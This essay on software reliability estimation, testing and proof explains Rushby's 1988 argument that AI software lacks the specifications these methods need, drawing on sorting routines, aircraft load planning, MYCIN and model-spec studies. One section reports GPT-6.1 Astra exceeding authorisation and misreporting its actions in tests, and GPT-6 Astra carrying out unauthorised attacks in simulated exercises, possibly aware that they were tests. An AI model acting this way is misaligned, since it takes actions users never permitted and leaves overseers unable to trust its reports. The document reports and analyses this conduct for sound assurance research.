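# Software reliability estimation, testing and proof, and the obstacles to applying them to AI

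## What quality assurance must establish, and why it needs a definition of failure

Software quality assurance is the part of software engineering that aims to ensure that a program meets the needs of the people who commission it, and to show them that it does. Engineers have three main ways to find out whether they can rely on a program. They estimate how often it will fail, run it on test cases, or prove mathematically that it has certain properties. All three developed around conventional software, such as telephone exchanges and flight controls. Somebody has usually written down what such software should do, but this is often not the case for artificial intelligence (AI) software.

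*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988) argues that this omission undermines all three methods. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, wrote the report for NASA with AI advice systems for airliner cockpits in mind. Its argument depends on a few terms that sound interchangeable but have different meanings, and they are easiest to learn from a small conventional program.

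### The vocabulary, on a sorting routine

TimSort is a sorting routine that Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002. Java and Android later adopted it, and it now runs on billions of devices. It reads a list from left to right, finds stretches that are already in order ("runs"), records their lengths, and merges neighbouring runs as it goes. The merging is meant to ensure that each recorded length exceeds the sum of the next two. Lengths that obey this rule grow very fast from the last entry to the first, so a few dozen entries cover even an enormous list. The programmers therefore reserved only a little memory for them.

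The original code checked the rule only on the last three entries. Suppose the recorded lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 does not exceed 20 + 30, the code merges the 25 and the 20 into a run of 45, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three entries pass because 80 exceeds 45 + 30, so the code stops. But 120 does not exceed 80 + 45, and the code does not check the rule there. With enough such violations, the record of lengths exceeds the memory allocated for it and the program crashes. De Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, describe how their group found the problem while trying to prove TimSort correct, and then built lists that trigger the crash.

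The inadequate check is a fault, a defect in the program that causes a failure when certain inputs or conditions occur. The crash is a failure, an occasion when the system does not behave as required. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if the inputs that trigger it rarely occur.

How often failures occur depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in real use. A demand is one complete request, here one list to sort. Reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a stated time, or number of demands, under stated conditions, so the same program can be more reliable for one user than for another. Rushby gives the example of a text editor whose reliability over eight hours is 0.97 when a secretary uses it and 0.83 when a hacker does. The original TimSort would almost never fail in a program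 that sorts customers' names, but it would be almost useless on a server that sorts lists sent by an attacker who knows about the fault.

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to judge an output against. For sorting, it requires that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the elements of the input. People tend to forget the second requirement, but without it a routine that always returns an empty list would comply. An oracle is a procedure that decides whether a test's outcome is a failure. For sorting, it can be a few lines of code that compare each element with its neighbour and check that each value occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

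The empty-list routine also shows the difference between verification and validation. In Rushby's usage, verification checks whether a program implements its specification, and validation checks whether it satisfies what its users originally required. Given the one-clause specification, the routine passes verification but fails validation. Standards draw the distinction less clearly. The chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* objects that the definitions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, provide no term for software that meets its written specification but behaves wrongly in circumstances nobody foresaw. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count that as a failure too, because they define a service failure to include cases where the specification poorly described what the system is for, as well as cases where the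 system departs from its specification. This broader definition is the useful one for AI, where the written specification may be thin or absent but users still have real needs.

Dynamic testing means running the software on chosen inputs and judging what it does, while static checking means examining the code, rules or model without running it. The two tend to catch different faults. The CWI group reasoned about the code statically and confirmed their reasoning dynamically, using lists that made the code crash.

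### What goes into each method and what comes out

Reliability estimation uses a record of when failures occurred, measured in running time and collected under conditions that resemble real use. From this record, a statistical model estimates a measure such as the expected number of failures per hour and forecasts how it will fall as programmers remove faults. According to Rushby, three circumstances typical of AI development make this forecast unreliable: doubt about what counts as a failure, a major shift in the operational profile between testing and use, and software that keeps changing.

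Dynamic testing runs a program on a set of inputs and uses an oracle to give a verdict on each one. The verdicts alone don't establish how the program behaves on untested inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. The TimSort fault is an example, since a tester could have sorted ordinary lists for years without seeing it.

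Mathematical verification treats two descriptions of the same program, usually its code and its specification, as mathematical texts and tries to prove that they agree on every permitted input. A failed attempt may reveal a fault. The proof for the repaired TimSort took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them manual. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) had set out to verify that the routine does its job. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, they report having verified that the new version terminates and throws no exceptions, which is a narrower result than proving that it sorts. Rushby names two ways a proof can mislead. It may contain a mistake, or it may be sound but irrelevant because the specification does not describe what the users need.

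### The kinds of AI software

Rushby took two definitions of AI from the software engineer David Parnas. The first defines AI by the problem, as the use of computers for tasks that previously required human intelligence. The second defines it by the technique, as programming with heuristics (rules of thumb that guide a search) and explicit representations of knowledge. Most AI software in 1988 fit both definitions.

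Its standard form was the knowledge-based system, which applies an inference engine to explicit rules and facts. A conventional program for converting temperatures has one procedure for Fahrenheit to Celsius and another for Celsius to Fahrenheit. A knowledge-based program can store just the equation C = (F − 32) × 5/9, which the engine solves for whichever value is missing. Expert systems work this way on a larger scale, often with hundreds of "if–then" rules that engineers have collected from specialists. When several rules apply at once, the engine needs a strategy for choosing among them.

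To build a learned system, developers choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then fits those numbers to data, so nobody writes the system's rules. Neural networks are the main example, and a language model is a neural network trained on text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools. It might read a file, run a command, and use the result to choose its next step. It can therefore fail during the task as well as at the end, for instance by deleting a file it had no permission to touch while reaching a correct answer.

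Parnas's second notion is dated, since a neural network contains no explicit representation of knowledge. The first is still current, and most of Rushby's argument depends on it.

### Rushby's argument

The argument starts from the premise that reliability estimation, dynamic testing and mathematical verification all depend on requirements and specifications, at least to the extent needed to determine whether the program has failed. Determining this doesn't always take a complete specification. Testers can count crashes without one, and a specialist who can recognise a wrong diagnosis can serve as an oracle without writing down what makes it wrong.

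All three methods need a definition of failure. For estimation and testing, it is enough that somebody can judge individual cases, but a proof covers inputs that nobody has looked at, so somebody must state the property as a general rule in advance. The property can be modest. For example, "throws no exceptions" makes sense even for a program whose full purpose nobody could formalise.

Rushby's premise about the requirements and specifications for AI software is that "generally there aren't any". He thought laziness was only part of the reason. Developers also find it hard to say beforehand what to expect of a system whose abilities will emerge from a partly experimental process.

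The two premises imply that failures can pass unnoticed. Almost any output may look reasonable when the system produces it, and the error may be discovered only much later, when a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic strips down the engine. Testers face the same problem as users, because they can't tell whether the outcome of a test is satisfactory.

Failures that users don't recognise make the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose a diagnostic system handles 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong, but its users recognise only 10 of the errors. The recorded failure rate is then 1%, when the true rate is 4%. Collecting more cases under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. If users also reject sound advice as wrong, nobody can tell whether the recorded rate is too high or too low.

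Rushby left open the possibility of assuring AI software, but concluded that developers should obtain requirements before applying the methods. To make that feasible, he proposed stating separately how well a system should perform and how badly it is allowed to perform.

### A matter of degree

The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and Rushby described a range of systems. At one end were systems meant to produce "interesting" or "provocative" results. At the other was an autonomous fault-diagnosis system whose requirements could be as rigorous as those of accounting software. Three present-day programs illustrate this range.

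The sorting routine lacks nothing. Its specification fits in a sentence, its oracle is a short program, and the verdict is immediate.

When a neural network labels scans as showing a malignant tumour or not, each label is right or wrong, and a laboratory can usually establish which from a tissue sample. Estimation and testing therefore make sense. But the laboratory result costs money and comes late. It may never come for patients whom the network declares healthy, since doctors have less reason to take a sample from them, which is Rushby's autopsy problem again. Also, no one can write down, in terms of the pixels, which images show a malignant tumour. If anyone could, there would be little reason to train a network. Without such a specification, no one can prove that the classifier is correct in general, though it might be possible to prove some narrower property.

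Failure is harder to define for a chat assistant asked to write a letter to a landlord. Many different letters would be acceptable, and which ones depends on things the tenant has not mentioned. *Specifications* (2024), a paper on engineering with language models, observes that applications such as customer support and question answering often depend on people to judge their outputs, because the task description leaves out essential context. Two sensible judges may disagree about the letter, and there may be no objective test to settle the disagreement. Even so, anyone would count a blank reply, or one that cites a nonexistent law, as a failure.

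When a user asks the same assistant to put forty surnames in alphabetical order, the oracle for the sorting routine applies almost unchanged. The lack of a specification is therefore due more to the task than to the technology, and one system can have a precise definition of failure for some demands and almost none for others.

### Inherent differences, accidental ones, and the other obstacles

Rushby divided the differences between AI software and conventional software into inherent and accidental ones. The two inherent differences are that AI software generally addresses a different kind of problem and generally solves it in a different way. These require new assurance techniques. The accidental differences come from culture, history and bias, and can be dealt with by adapting established techniques or abandoning the practices responsible. His main example was that developers built AI systems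 by continually tinkering with a prototype, with no requirements document or systematic tests. He accepted that prototypes can help people discover their requirements, but objected to releasing them as products. He also pointed out that most of the code in an AI system is conventional, including the inference engine and the code that handles input and output.

The specification is missing partly because some tasks are inherently hard to define, such as writing "a good letter", and partly out of habit. Rushby wrote that the nature of the tasks often precludes "(or is claimed to preclude)" precise requirements, which suggests that the claim is not always true. He quotes Green and Keyes, two writers on expert systems, who describe the resulting circle in which nobody demands verification and validation of such systems because nobody knows how to do it, and nobody knows how because nobody has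 done it.

Other obstacles would remain even with a perfect specification. Heuristic methods tend to make AI software fragile, so very similar inputs may produce wildly different outputs. Even with a flawless oracle, a tester would therefore learn little about the inputs between those tested. In a rule base, the order in which the engine tries the rules can change the answer, and some inference engines take logical shortcuts for speed, so a rule that looks correct may not work as written. For reliability estimation, Rushby knew of no systematic failure data for any AI software in 1988, and thought it rash to guess whether the conventional models would predict anything about it.

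Rushby's later work puts more weight on another obstacle, that people do not understand how the system works internally. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a tradition of assurance that requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and reports that this is considered infeasible for AI and machine learning. The 2025 revision explains that the tradition requires this understanding because testing alone is insufficient when people need very high confidence. A better specification does not help much, because an assessor could know the correct output for every scan in the archive and still not know why the tumour classifier produces it, or whether the classifier will still be correct next year with a new scanner.

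*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) therefore argues that assurance should aim at "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". For a cockpit aid, that would mean asking what the crew and the rest of the aircraft do when the advice is wrong. Engineers can often specify that response even when they cannot specify good advice.

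## Writing requirements against which a failure can be judged

Engineers try to settle requirements before they write code, because a mistake in a requirement is much more expensive to correct once the system is finished. According to studies that Rushby cites, repairing such a mistake during implementation costs 10 to 100 times as much as repairing it at the requirements stage.

### A testable requirement and an untestable one

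Suppose an airline wants a cockpit warning for low fuel. A first draft of the requirement might read, "The system shall warn the crew promptly when fuel is low." Two testers could watch the warning appear after four seconds, with 700 kilograms left in the tank, and disagree about whether the warning was prompt and whether the fuel was low.

A better version is, "When a wing tank holds less than 600 kilograms of fuel, the display shall show LOW FUEL within one second." A tester can set a simulated tank to 599 kilograms and use a timer to check whether the message appears within one second.

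The figure of 600 kilograms needs a reason. Suppose the airline wants the crew to have 30 minutes' warning, and each engine draws 1,200 kilograms an hour from its own tank, so 600 kilograms lasts 30 minutes. If the engineers record this derivation next to the requirement, it is traceable, meaning that a reader can follow it back to the need it serves. If the airline later fits engines that burn 1,500 kilograms an hour, 600 kilograms will last only 24 minutes, and a reader of the record can see that the figure must rise to 750.

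Rushby takes four criteria for a good specification from the software engineer Barry Boehm. It should be complete, with no missing parts. It should be consistent, meaning that its provisions don't conflict and each can be traced to a clear origin. It should be feasible, meaning that the system's benefits over its lifetime exceed its costs. It should also be testable, meaning that there is an affordable way to check whether the software complies. The improved fuel requirement is testable and traceable but still incomplete, because it doesn't cover a broken fuel sensor.

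It also depends on an assumption about the engines. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an American expert committee, argues that developers should state such assumptions as prominently as the requirements themselves. Its example is guidance software that was dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. The report also complains that requirements often form a long list in which the crucial items are not marked, and it recommends separating those from the desirable ones.

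### Service, desired competency and minimum competency

Rushby had proposed a similar separation for AI software in 1988. He first set aside an AI system's service requirements, which include its input and output formats, its processing rate and the explanations it must offer. He saw no reason to write these less rigorously than for any other program.

The rest are competency requirements, which concern knowledge or invite comparison with human skill. His example is a system that must diagnose faults in a machine, from the read-outs of two modules, "at the level of competence of factory experts". This has the same defect as the first draft of the fuel warning, since it leaves open which experts, which faults, and how often the system may do worse than the experts.

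Rushby divided competency requirements into two kinds. The desired competency requirement describes how well the system should perform, and the minimum competency requirement, or minimum requirement for short, defines how badly it is allowed to perform. He accepted that desired competency might have to stay vague, but he wanted the parties to agree on the standard of comparison before construction began. The standard also has to be realistic. If experts in a field agree with each other in only 70% of cases, it makes no sense to require a system to agree with any one of them in 90%.

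He was more hopeful about stating minimum requirements precisely, especially for systems that optimise something. It may be hard to find the best solution and just as hard to confirm that it is the best, but easy to check that a proposed solution is valid.

### The aircraft-loading planner

Rushby's main example is AALPS, the Automated Air Load Planning System, an expert system that his institute developed. It planned how to load an army division's equipment, such as tanks and helicopters, onto transport aircraft. Its users wanted a near-optimal load. But an optimal load is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a given plan is optimal.

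Some of the equipment leaves the aircraft by parachute. Moving a heavy vehicle towards the exit and dropping it shifts the aircraft's centre of gravity, and if it shifts too far the aircraft becomes unstable. The minimum requirement is therefore that the aircraft's trim, its balance in flight, stays within certain limits at every stage of unloading. A separate program can check this by reading the plan and calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

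Suppose an empty aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and balances 20 metres behind its nose, and the centre of gravity must stay between 19 and 21.5 metres. The aircraft carries a 12-tonne vehicle and a 6-tonne vehicle, which leave by a ramp at 29 metres. Plan A puts the heavy vehicle at 18 metres and the light one behind it at 22. The program finds the centre of gravity by multiplying each weight by its position, adding the results and dividing by the total weight: (40 × 20 + 12 × 18 + 6 × 22) / 58 = 19.8 metres. Plan B puts the heavy vehicle at 22 metres and the light one in front of it at 14, which also gives 19.8. In both plans the rear vehicle leaves first.

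| Stage | Plan A (metres) | Plan B (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Rear vehicle at the ramp | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Rear vehicle dropped | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| Front vehicle at the ramp | 22.1 | 21.2 |
| Front vehicle dropped | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The plans balance equally well at take-off, but plan A breaks the limit when the heavy vehicle reaches the ramp with nothing left in front to offset it. The checking program detects this without using information about how AALPS chose the plan. Engineers could run the program on every plan or try to prove that AALPS never produces one that breaks the limit.

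A system can meet a minimum requirement on its own and still be useless. A planner that left every vehicle on the runway would meet the trim limit, because an empty aircraft stays in trim. Similarly, the sorting routine that always returns an empty list meets half of its specification. The trim limit therefore needs a second requirement alongside it, such as a minimum share of the cargo to be loaded. Rushby expected the minimum requirements for demanding systems to include two general ones: every input should produce some output, and equivalent inputs should produce equivalent outputs.

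### Friend or foe

For some systems, nobody can write a check that covers every answer. Rushby describes a system that classifies an aircraft as friendly or hostile from what is known about it. Its developers put everything they know about telling the two apart into its rules, so they have nothing left from which to write an independent specification and can't check in general whether its answers are correct.

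Requirements can still exclude particular disasters. Rushby suggests the rule that an aircraft whose fire-control radar has locked on to you is hostile, whatever the other indications. Other indications can mislead. He mentions a claim that British ships' radar in the Falklands War did not classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because the missiles' radar signature identified them as belonging to France, a NATO ally.

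The rule does not cover aircraft that have not locked on, which may be most of them. A system that labelled every aircraft hostile would also obey the rule, and would get friendly crews killed. A second rule could forbid the system to label an aircraft hostile when, for example, the aircraft follows a filed flight plan and answers a coded radio challenge. But each rule covers only situations somebody has thought of, and these two rules may conflict when a friendly aircraft locks on by mistake.

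### What training data leave open

The developers of a learned system don't write rules of this kind. They collect examples with recorded answers and choose a loss function, a formula that compares each prediction with the recorded answer and gives worse predictions higher scores. Training adjusts the parameters until the average score is low. The developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training. In effect, their one written requirement is that the average error should be small on cases like these.

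That requirement is precise and testable, but many different models can satisfy it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in the equation favours x = 3 over x = 7. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on the kept-back examples. Which model it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters and other chance elements of training.

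To see whether this matters, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On the standard test, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer would have considered them interchangeable. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict which classifiers would do better on the pixelated images. Even on the standard test, pairs of classifiers disagreed on an average of 16% of the images.

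The group found a similar effect in a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, which they trained ten times with different random starting values in the final stage. The ten versions varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that sample size alone did not explain the difference.

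D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another problem, in which the model that best fits the data behaves wrongly. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought cancerous. Any model that fitted those data as well as possible would have used the ink, so the developers would need different data. When a procedure is underspecified, a good model fits the data, but other models fit them equally well. Additional requirements can then help, and the group's results suggest that imposing them need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

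They describe three forms of test that can lead to such requirements. For the tumour classifier, a developer might require at least 90% accuracy for each scanner in the training data, at least 85% for a scanner the model has never encountered, and no change in the label when a scan is brightened slightly. All three requirements can be tested, although none defines a tumour.

Later researchers have mostly studied the whole set of near-equal models, which they call a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the best model is wrong on 10% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on 11% or fewer. The choice of tolerance is a judgement that depends on the application, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out. Developers can estimate how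 much the models in the set disagree without training all of them. In experiments reported in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied group of models gave nearly the same estimate as a set of about two million.

The choice among these models can greatly affect the people they assess. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that when such models predict whether offenders will reoffend, one drawn at random from the set may discriminate significantly more than the least discriminatory one. A requirement on accuracy alone does not control how much the chosen model discriminates. Clinicians' expectations can also narrow the choice. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) tests a prostate-cancer risk model for places where, as a single measurement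 rises, the predicted risk moves in the opposite direction from what clinicians expect.

### Behaviour documents as specifications

Developers of language models also write down in ordinary prose how they want a model to behave. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and other developers call theirs constitutions. Developers use these documents to shape a model's training, and an assessor can use them afterwards to judge an answer, so they are the closest thing a chat assistant has to a written specification.

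In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in such documents by setting principles against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which an assistant could not fully honour both values, and versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. In one, a user about to face a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

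Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. For each request, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers scored all twelve answers on this scale and used the spread of the scores to measure how far the models disagreed. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

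The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which they described as the only detailed document of its kind then public. Three language models from different companies graded the answers by majority vote. The graders faulted all five answers in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other. Within the strong-disagreement group, the rate ranged from 0.7% at the lower end of disagreement to 9.7% at the upper end.

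Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no way to comply. This is plausible but not conclusive, since five models from one company may share a defect. Individual cases gave firmer evidence. For some requests about information that could serve either research or harm, a helpful answer conflicted with the safety principles and a refusal conflicted with the principle of assuming good intentions, so the document is inconsistent on those requests by Boehm's criteria.

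In other cases the document was too permissive to be informative. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others only refused, but the graders passed them all. In Rushby's terms, the document served there as a minimum requirement but not as a desired one.

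The graders also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a home-school science curriculum left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One grader accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The researchers found that most disputes came from different readings of the principles rather than from carelessness. They had designed the scenarios to be difficult, so graders would probably agree more often on everyday requests, but an assessor most needs the document to settle the difficult ones.

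### Staying within scope as a condition of release

Some requirements for agents are easier to state than what makes a good conversation. An agent should act only where its user has authorised it to, and it should report truthfully what it did. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model partly because it fell short of both requirements.

OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its actions. Yet it had become less prone to stopping before a task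 is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes it as better at complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits.

The model had therefore improved on something like a desired competency requirement but fallen below something like a minimum competency requirement, and the shortfall determined the outcome. Rushby predicted in 1988 that the deployment of AI software for serious purposes might depend less on evidence of how well it performs than on guarantees about how badly it can perform.

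The resemblance is not exact, because a minimum requirement in Rushby's sense is a limit that somebody writes down beforehand, and Jain's published remarks include no figure for how often a model may overstep. Jain also described safety as a trade-off, whereas an aircraft's trim limit stays the same even when a plan fits in more tanks.

Tests of an earlier model show why the limit should apply to the whole system in use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs. In some tests it did so even though its instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope. OpenAI released the model with safeguards that the institute's tests had left out. The model may also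 have behaved differently in the tests because it recognised that they were simulations.

If the instructions list every permitted target, a failure can be judged mechanically, because any action on an unlisted target counts as one. Users seldom supply such a list. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines what happens when they don't, using 69 families of tasks in which an agent helps to run and maintain software. The researchers varied how clearly the instructions stated the aim and identified the target, and how much damage a wrong action could do. The correct safe action stayed the same throughout, so a fixed program could tell whether the agent had succeeded safely, acted on the wrong target or done more than the task called for. The program relied on a precise definition of failure that the agent's instructions did not contain. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the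 instructions were vague about it, while signs that a mistake would do wide damage had only a weak effect.

### Whether a task that can be specified needs AI

One possible objection to writing requirements for AI software is that if people can state exactly what a system should do, they can program it in the ordinary way, and if they can't, they have no requirement to test against. Rushby partly agrees, noting that building a prototype with AI techniques sometimes clarifies a problem so well that engineers can write the final system as conventional software. He concludes that the software with the strictest requirements should be the least "AI-like" in its behaviour.

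The objection wrongly assumes that describing an acceptable answer also gives a method for finding one. AALPS is a counterexample, because the trim calculation takes a few lines and doesn't reveal where to put the tanks. Fault diagnosis is another. Suppose an electrical circuit has 30 components, each either working or broken, which makes about a billion combinations. An engineer with an accurate mathematical model of the circuit could calculate the symptoms of each combination until one matched, but at a thousandth of a second per combination the full search would take twelve days. Checking a single proposed diagnosis takes one calculation. *Formal verification of AI software* (Rushby and Whitehurst, 1989) later proposed two ways of specifying expert systems formally, constraint satisfaction and model inversion. The loading planner seems to be a natural example of the first, and the circuit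 of the second.

The reply is weaker than it first appears, even for the circuit. Two different faults may produce the same symptoms, so a diagnosis can pass the check and still identify the wrong component. The trim calculation shows that a plan is safe to fly but not that it is good, and confirming that no better plan exists may be as hard as finding the best one.

The reply that people can recognise a correct answer mostly fails for classification. To recognise that "hostile" is the right label for an aircraft, a checker has to do the classifier's job. The tumour classifier avoids this problem only because a tissue sample supplies information that the scan lacks. The reply fails differently for a letter to a landlord or a curriculum that omits evolution. Each person can recognise an answer they find acceptable, but a requirement is possible only if they agree on which answers are acceptable.

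## Deciding whether a test has failed

Even when everyone agrees on what a program should do, a tester may be unable to tell whether its output is correct. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described it in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), where she called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

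People write many such programs because nobody knows the answer. Engineers use a computer to predict how a new bridge will sway in the wind because they can't do the calculation by hand, so they can't check the prediction by hand either. Other programs produce more output than anyone could read. Weyuker observed that testers can still often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. If the program predicts that the bridge will sway by two kilometres, they can reject the prediction.

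Most testers therefore work with oracles that are sometimes wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, in which the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong, from a false alarm, in which the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also separates an actual failure from the judgement about it, and warns that errors of judgement can make a reliability estimate look more precise than it is. Oracles differ in the resources they require and in which of the two mistakes they tend to produce.

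### Specifications, second programs and injected faults

A specification is easy to apply when a short program can check it, as with sorting or the trim of a loaded aircraft. Most of the effort goes into writing it. The check's typical error is to miss a failure, because it covers only what somebody thought to write down.

The same kind of oracle works for some agents. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents that book flights, arrange meetings and handle customers' orders. The checking program inspects the records the agent leaves behind rather than what it writes. For a flight, it checks that the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name. But a check limited to those two fields would also pass an agent that booked the right flight and cancelled another passenger's reservation.

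If testers can't check the output directly, they can write a second program for the same task and compare the results. Weyuker discussed this method under the name "pseudo-oracle". Writing the second program may double the programming work. A disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. If both programmers misread the same requirement, the programs may agree on a wrong answer and the testers will miss the failure.

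Rushby suggested using a linear model as an easier way to get a second opinion on systems that imitate expert judgement. A linear model multiplies each piece of evidence by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Psychologists had found that these models often outperform the experts they imitate. In an experiment he cites, judges predicted students' grades at the University of Oregon. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect. Linear models fitted to the judges' own predictions reached 0.43, a model with equal weights reached 0.60, and one fitted to the actual grades reached 0.69.

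Linear models do well when a higher value of each piece of evidence always points the same way, whatever the other evidence indicates. For example, better school marks generally point to better university grades. Rushby saw two uses for linear models in such fields. They set a minimum standard, since a complex system has little benefit if it can't clearly outperform a simple equation. They can also screen test cases, so that experts mainly examine the ones where the system and the equation disagree.

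Suppose the two agree on 850 of 1,000 cases. An expert examines the 150 disagreements and a random 50 of the agreements, which is 200 cases instead of 1,000. If one of the 50 is wrong, the best estimate is that 17 of the 850 are wrong, although the small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Without the random 50, the tester could not estimate how many failures the screening had missed.

When engineers have an accurate model of a machine, they can create test cases whose answers they already know. Rushby proposed doing this for an electrical circuit by putting a fault into its mathematical model, calculating the symptoms, and giving them to the diagnostic system. The tester then compares the system's diagnosis with the fault. The process can run automatically, so the main work is building the model.

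Different faults can cause the same symptoms, so simply comparing each diagnosis with the injected fault marks some reasonable diagnoses as failures. The tester can avoid these false alarms by accepting any diagnosis whose fault produces the same symptoms in the model. This doesn't establish whether the model resembles the real machine, or whether the injected faults resemble those that occur in service.

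### Reference labels and expert panels

Developers of learned systems usually rely on reference labels, which are recorded answers to a fixed set of cases. Labels can be expensive to collect, but developers can reuse them for every new version. A wrong label can fail a correct answer or pass an incorrect one. If 4% of the labels in a two-way classification are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 96%, and one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes can score higher.

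For some tasks, an objective label is available but doesn't settle whether the system did its job. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system that recommended drugs for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the cause. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the project's experience, explains why the group did not simply judge MYCIN's advice by the laboratory's eventual finding. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against four likely bacteria, and the laboratory then finds a rare fifth one that no expert expected. It is hard to call that advice wrong. The patient's outcome is no better as a label, because patients can die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one.

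The group therefore asked experts to judge the advice. In its first two studies, the experts knew they were assessing a computer program, and they approved of about 75% of its advice. The developers had hoped for 90%, but they didn't know how well a human specialist would have scored. Some evaluators also seemed to hold the computer to a different standard. One doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Expert time was also a problem. In the second study, some evaluators took more than 12 months to return their forms.

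The third study, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), concealed the computer's involvement. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. For each case, MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each recommended a treatment based on the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received, put the ten recommendations into a standard format and a random order, and sent them to eight specialists at other institutions. Each specialist rated each recommendation as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

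MYCIN received 80 ratings, of which 52, or 65%, were favourable. The best human score was 50, or 62.5%, and the student's was 24, or 30%. Rushby says the experts judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations correct, but they were asked whether a treatment was acceptable, which is a looser standard. A lead of two ratings does not show that MYCIN was better than the best doctor. The cases were also few and deliberately difficult, so the result does not give a failure rate for ordinary patients.

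Yu and colleagues also checked whether each treatment would have worked against the organism that the laboratory later identified. MYCIN's treatments would have worked in all ten cases. So would those of three of the Stanford doctors and those the patients actually received. The student's would have failed in three cases. But a doctor who gives every patient several powerful drugs will seldom fail this test, so it misses overprescribing that a panel of specialists can detect. The doctors treating the patients had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

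A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that 37 of the panel's 800 ratings were inconsistent. In 15 cases, a specialist rejected a treatment identical to the one they had recommended themselves, and in the other 22, a specialist rated identical treatments differently. The specialists were told to judge only the choice of drug, but some seem to have reacted to the doses as well.

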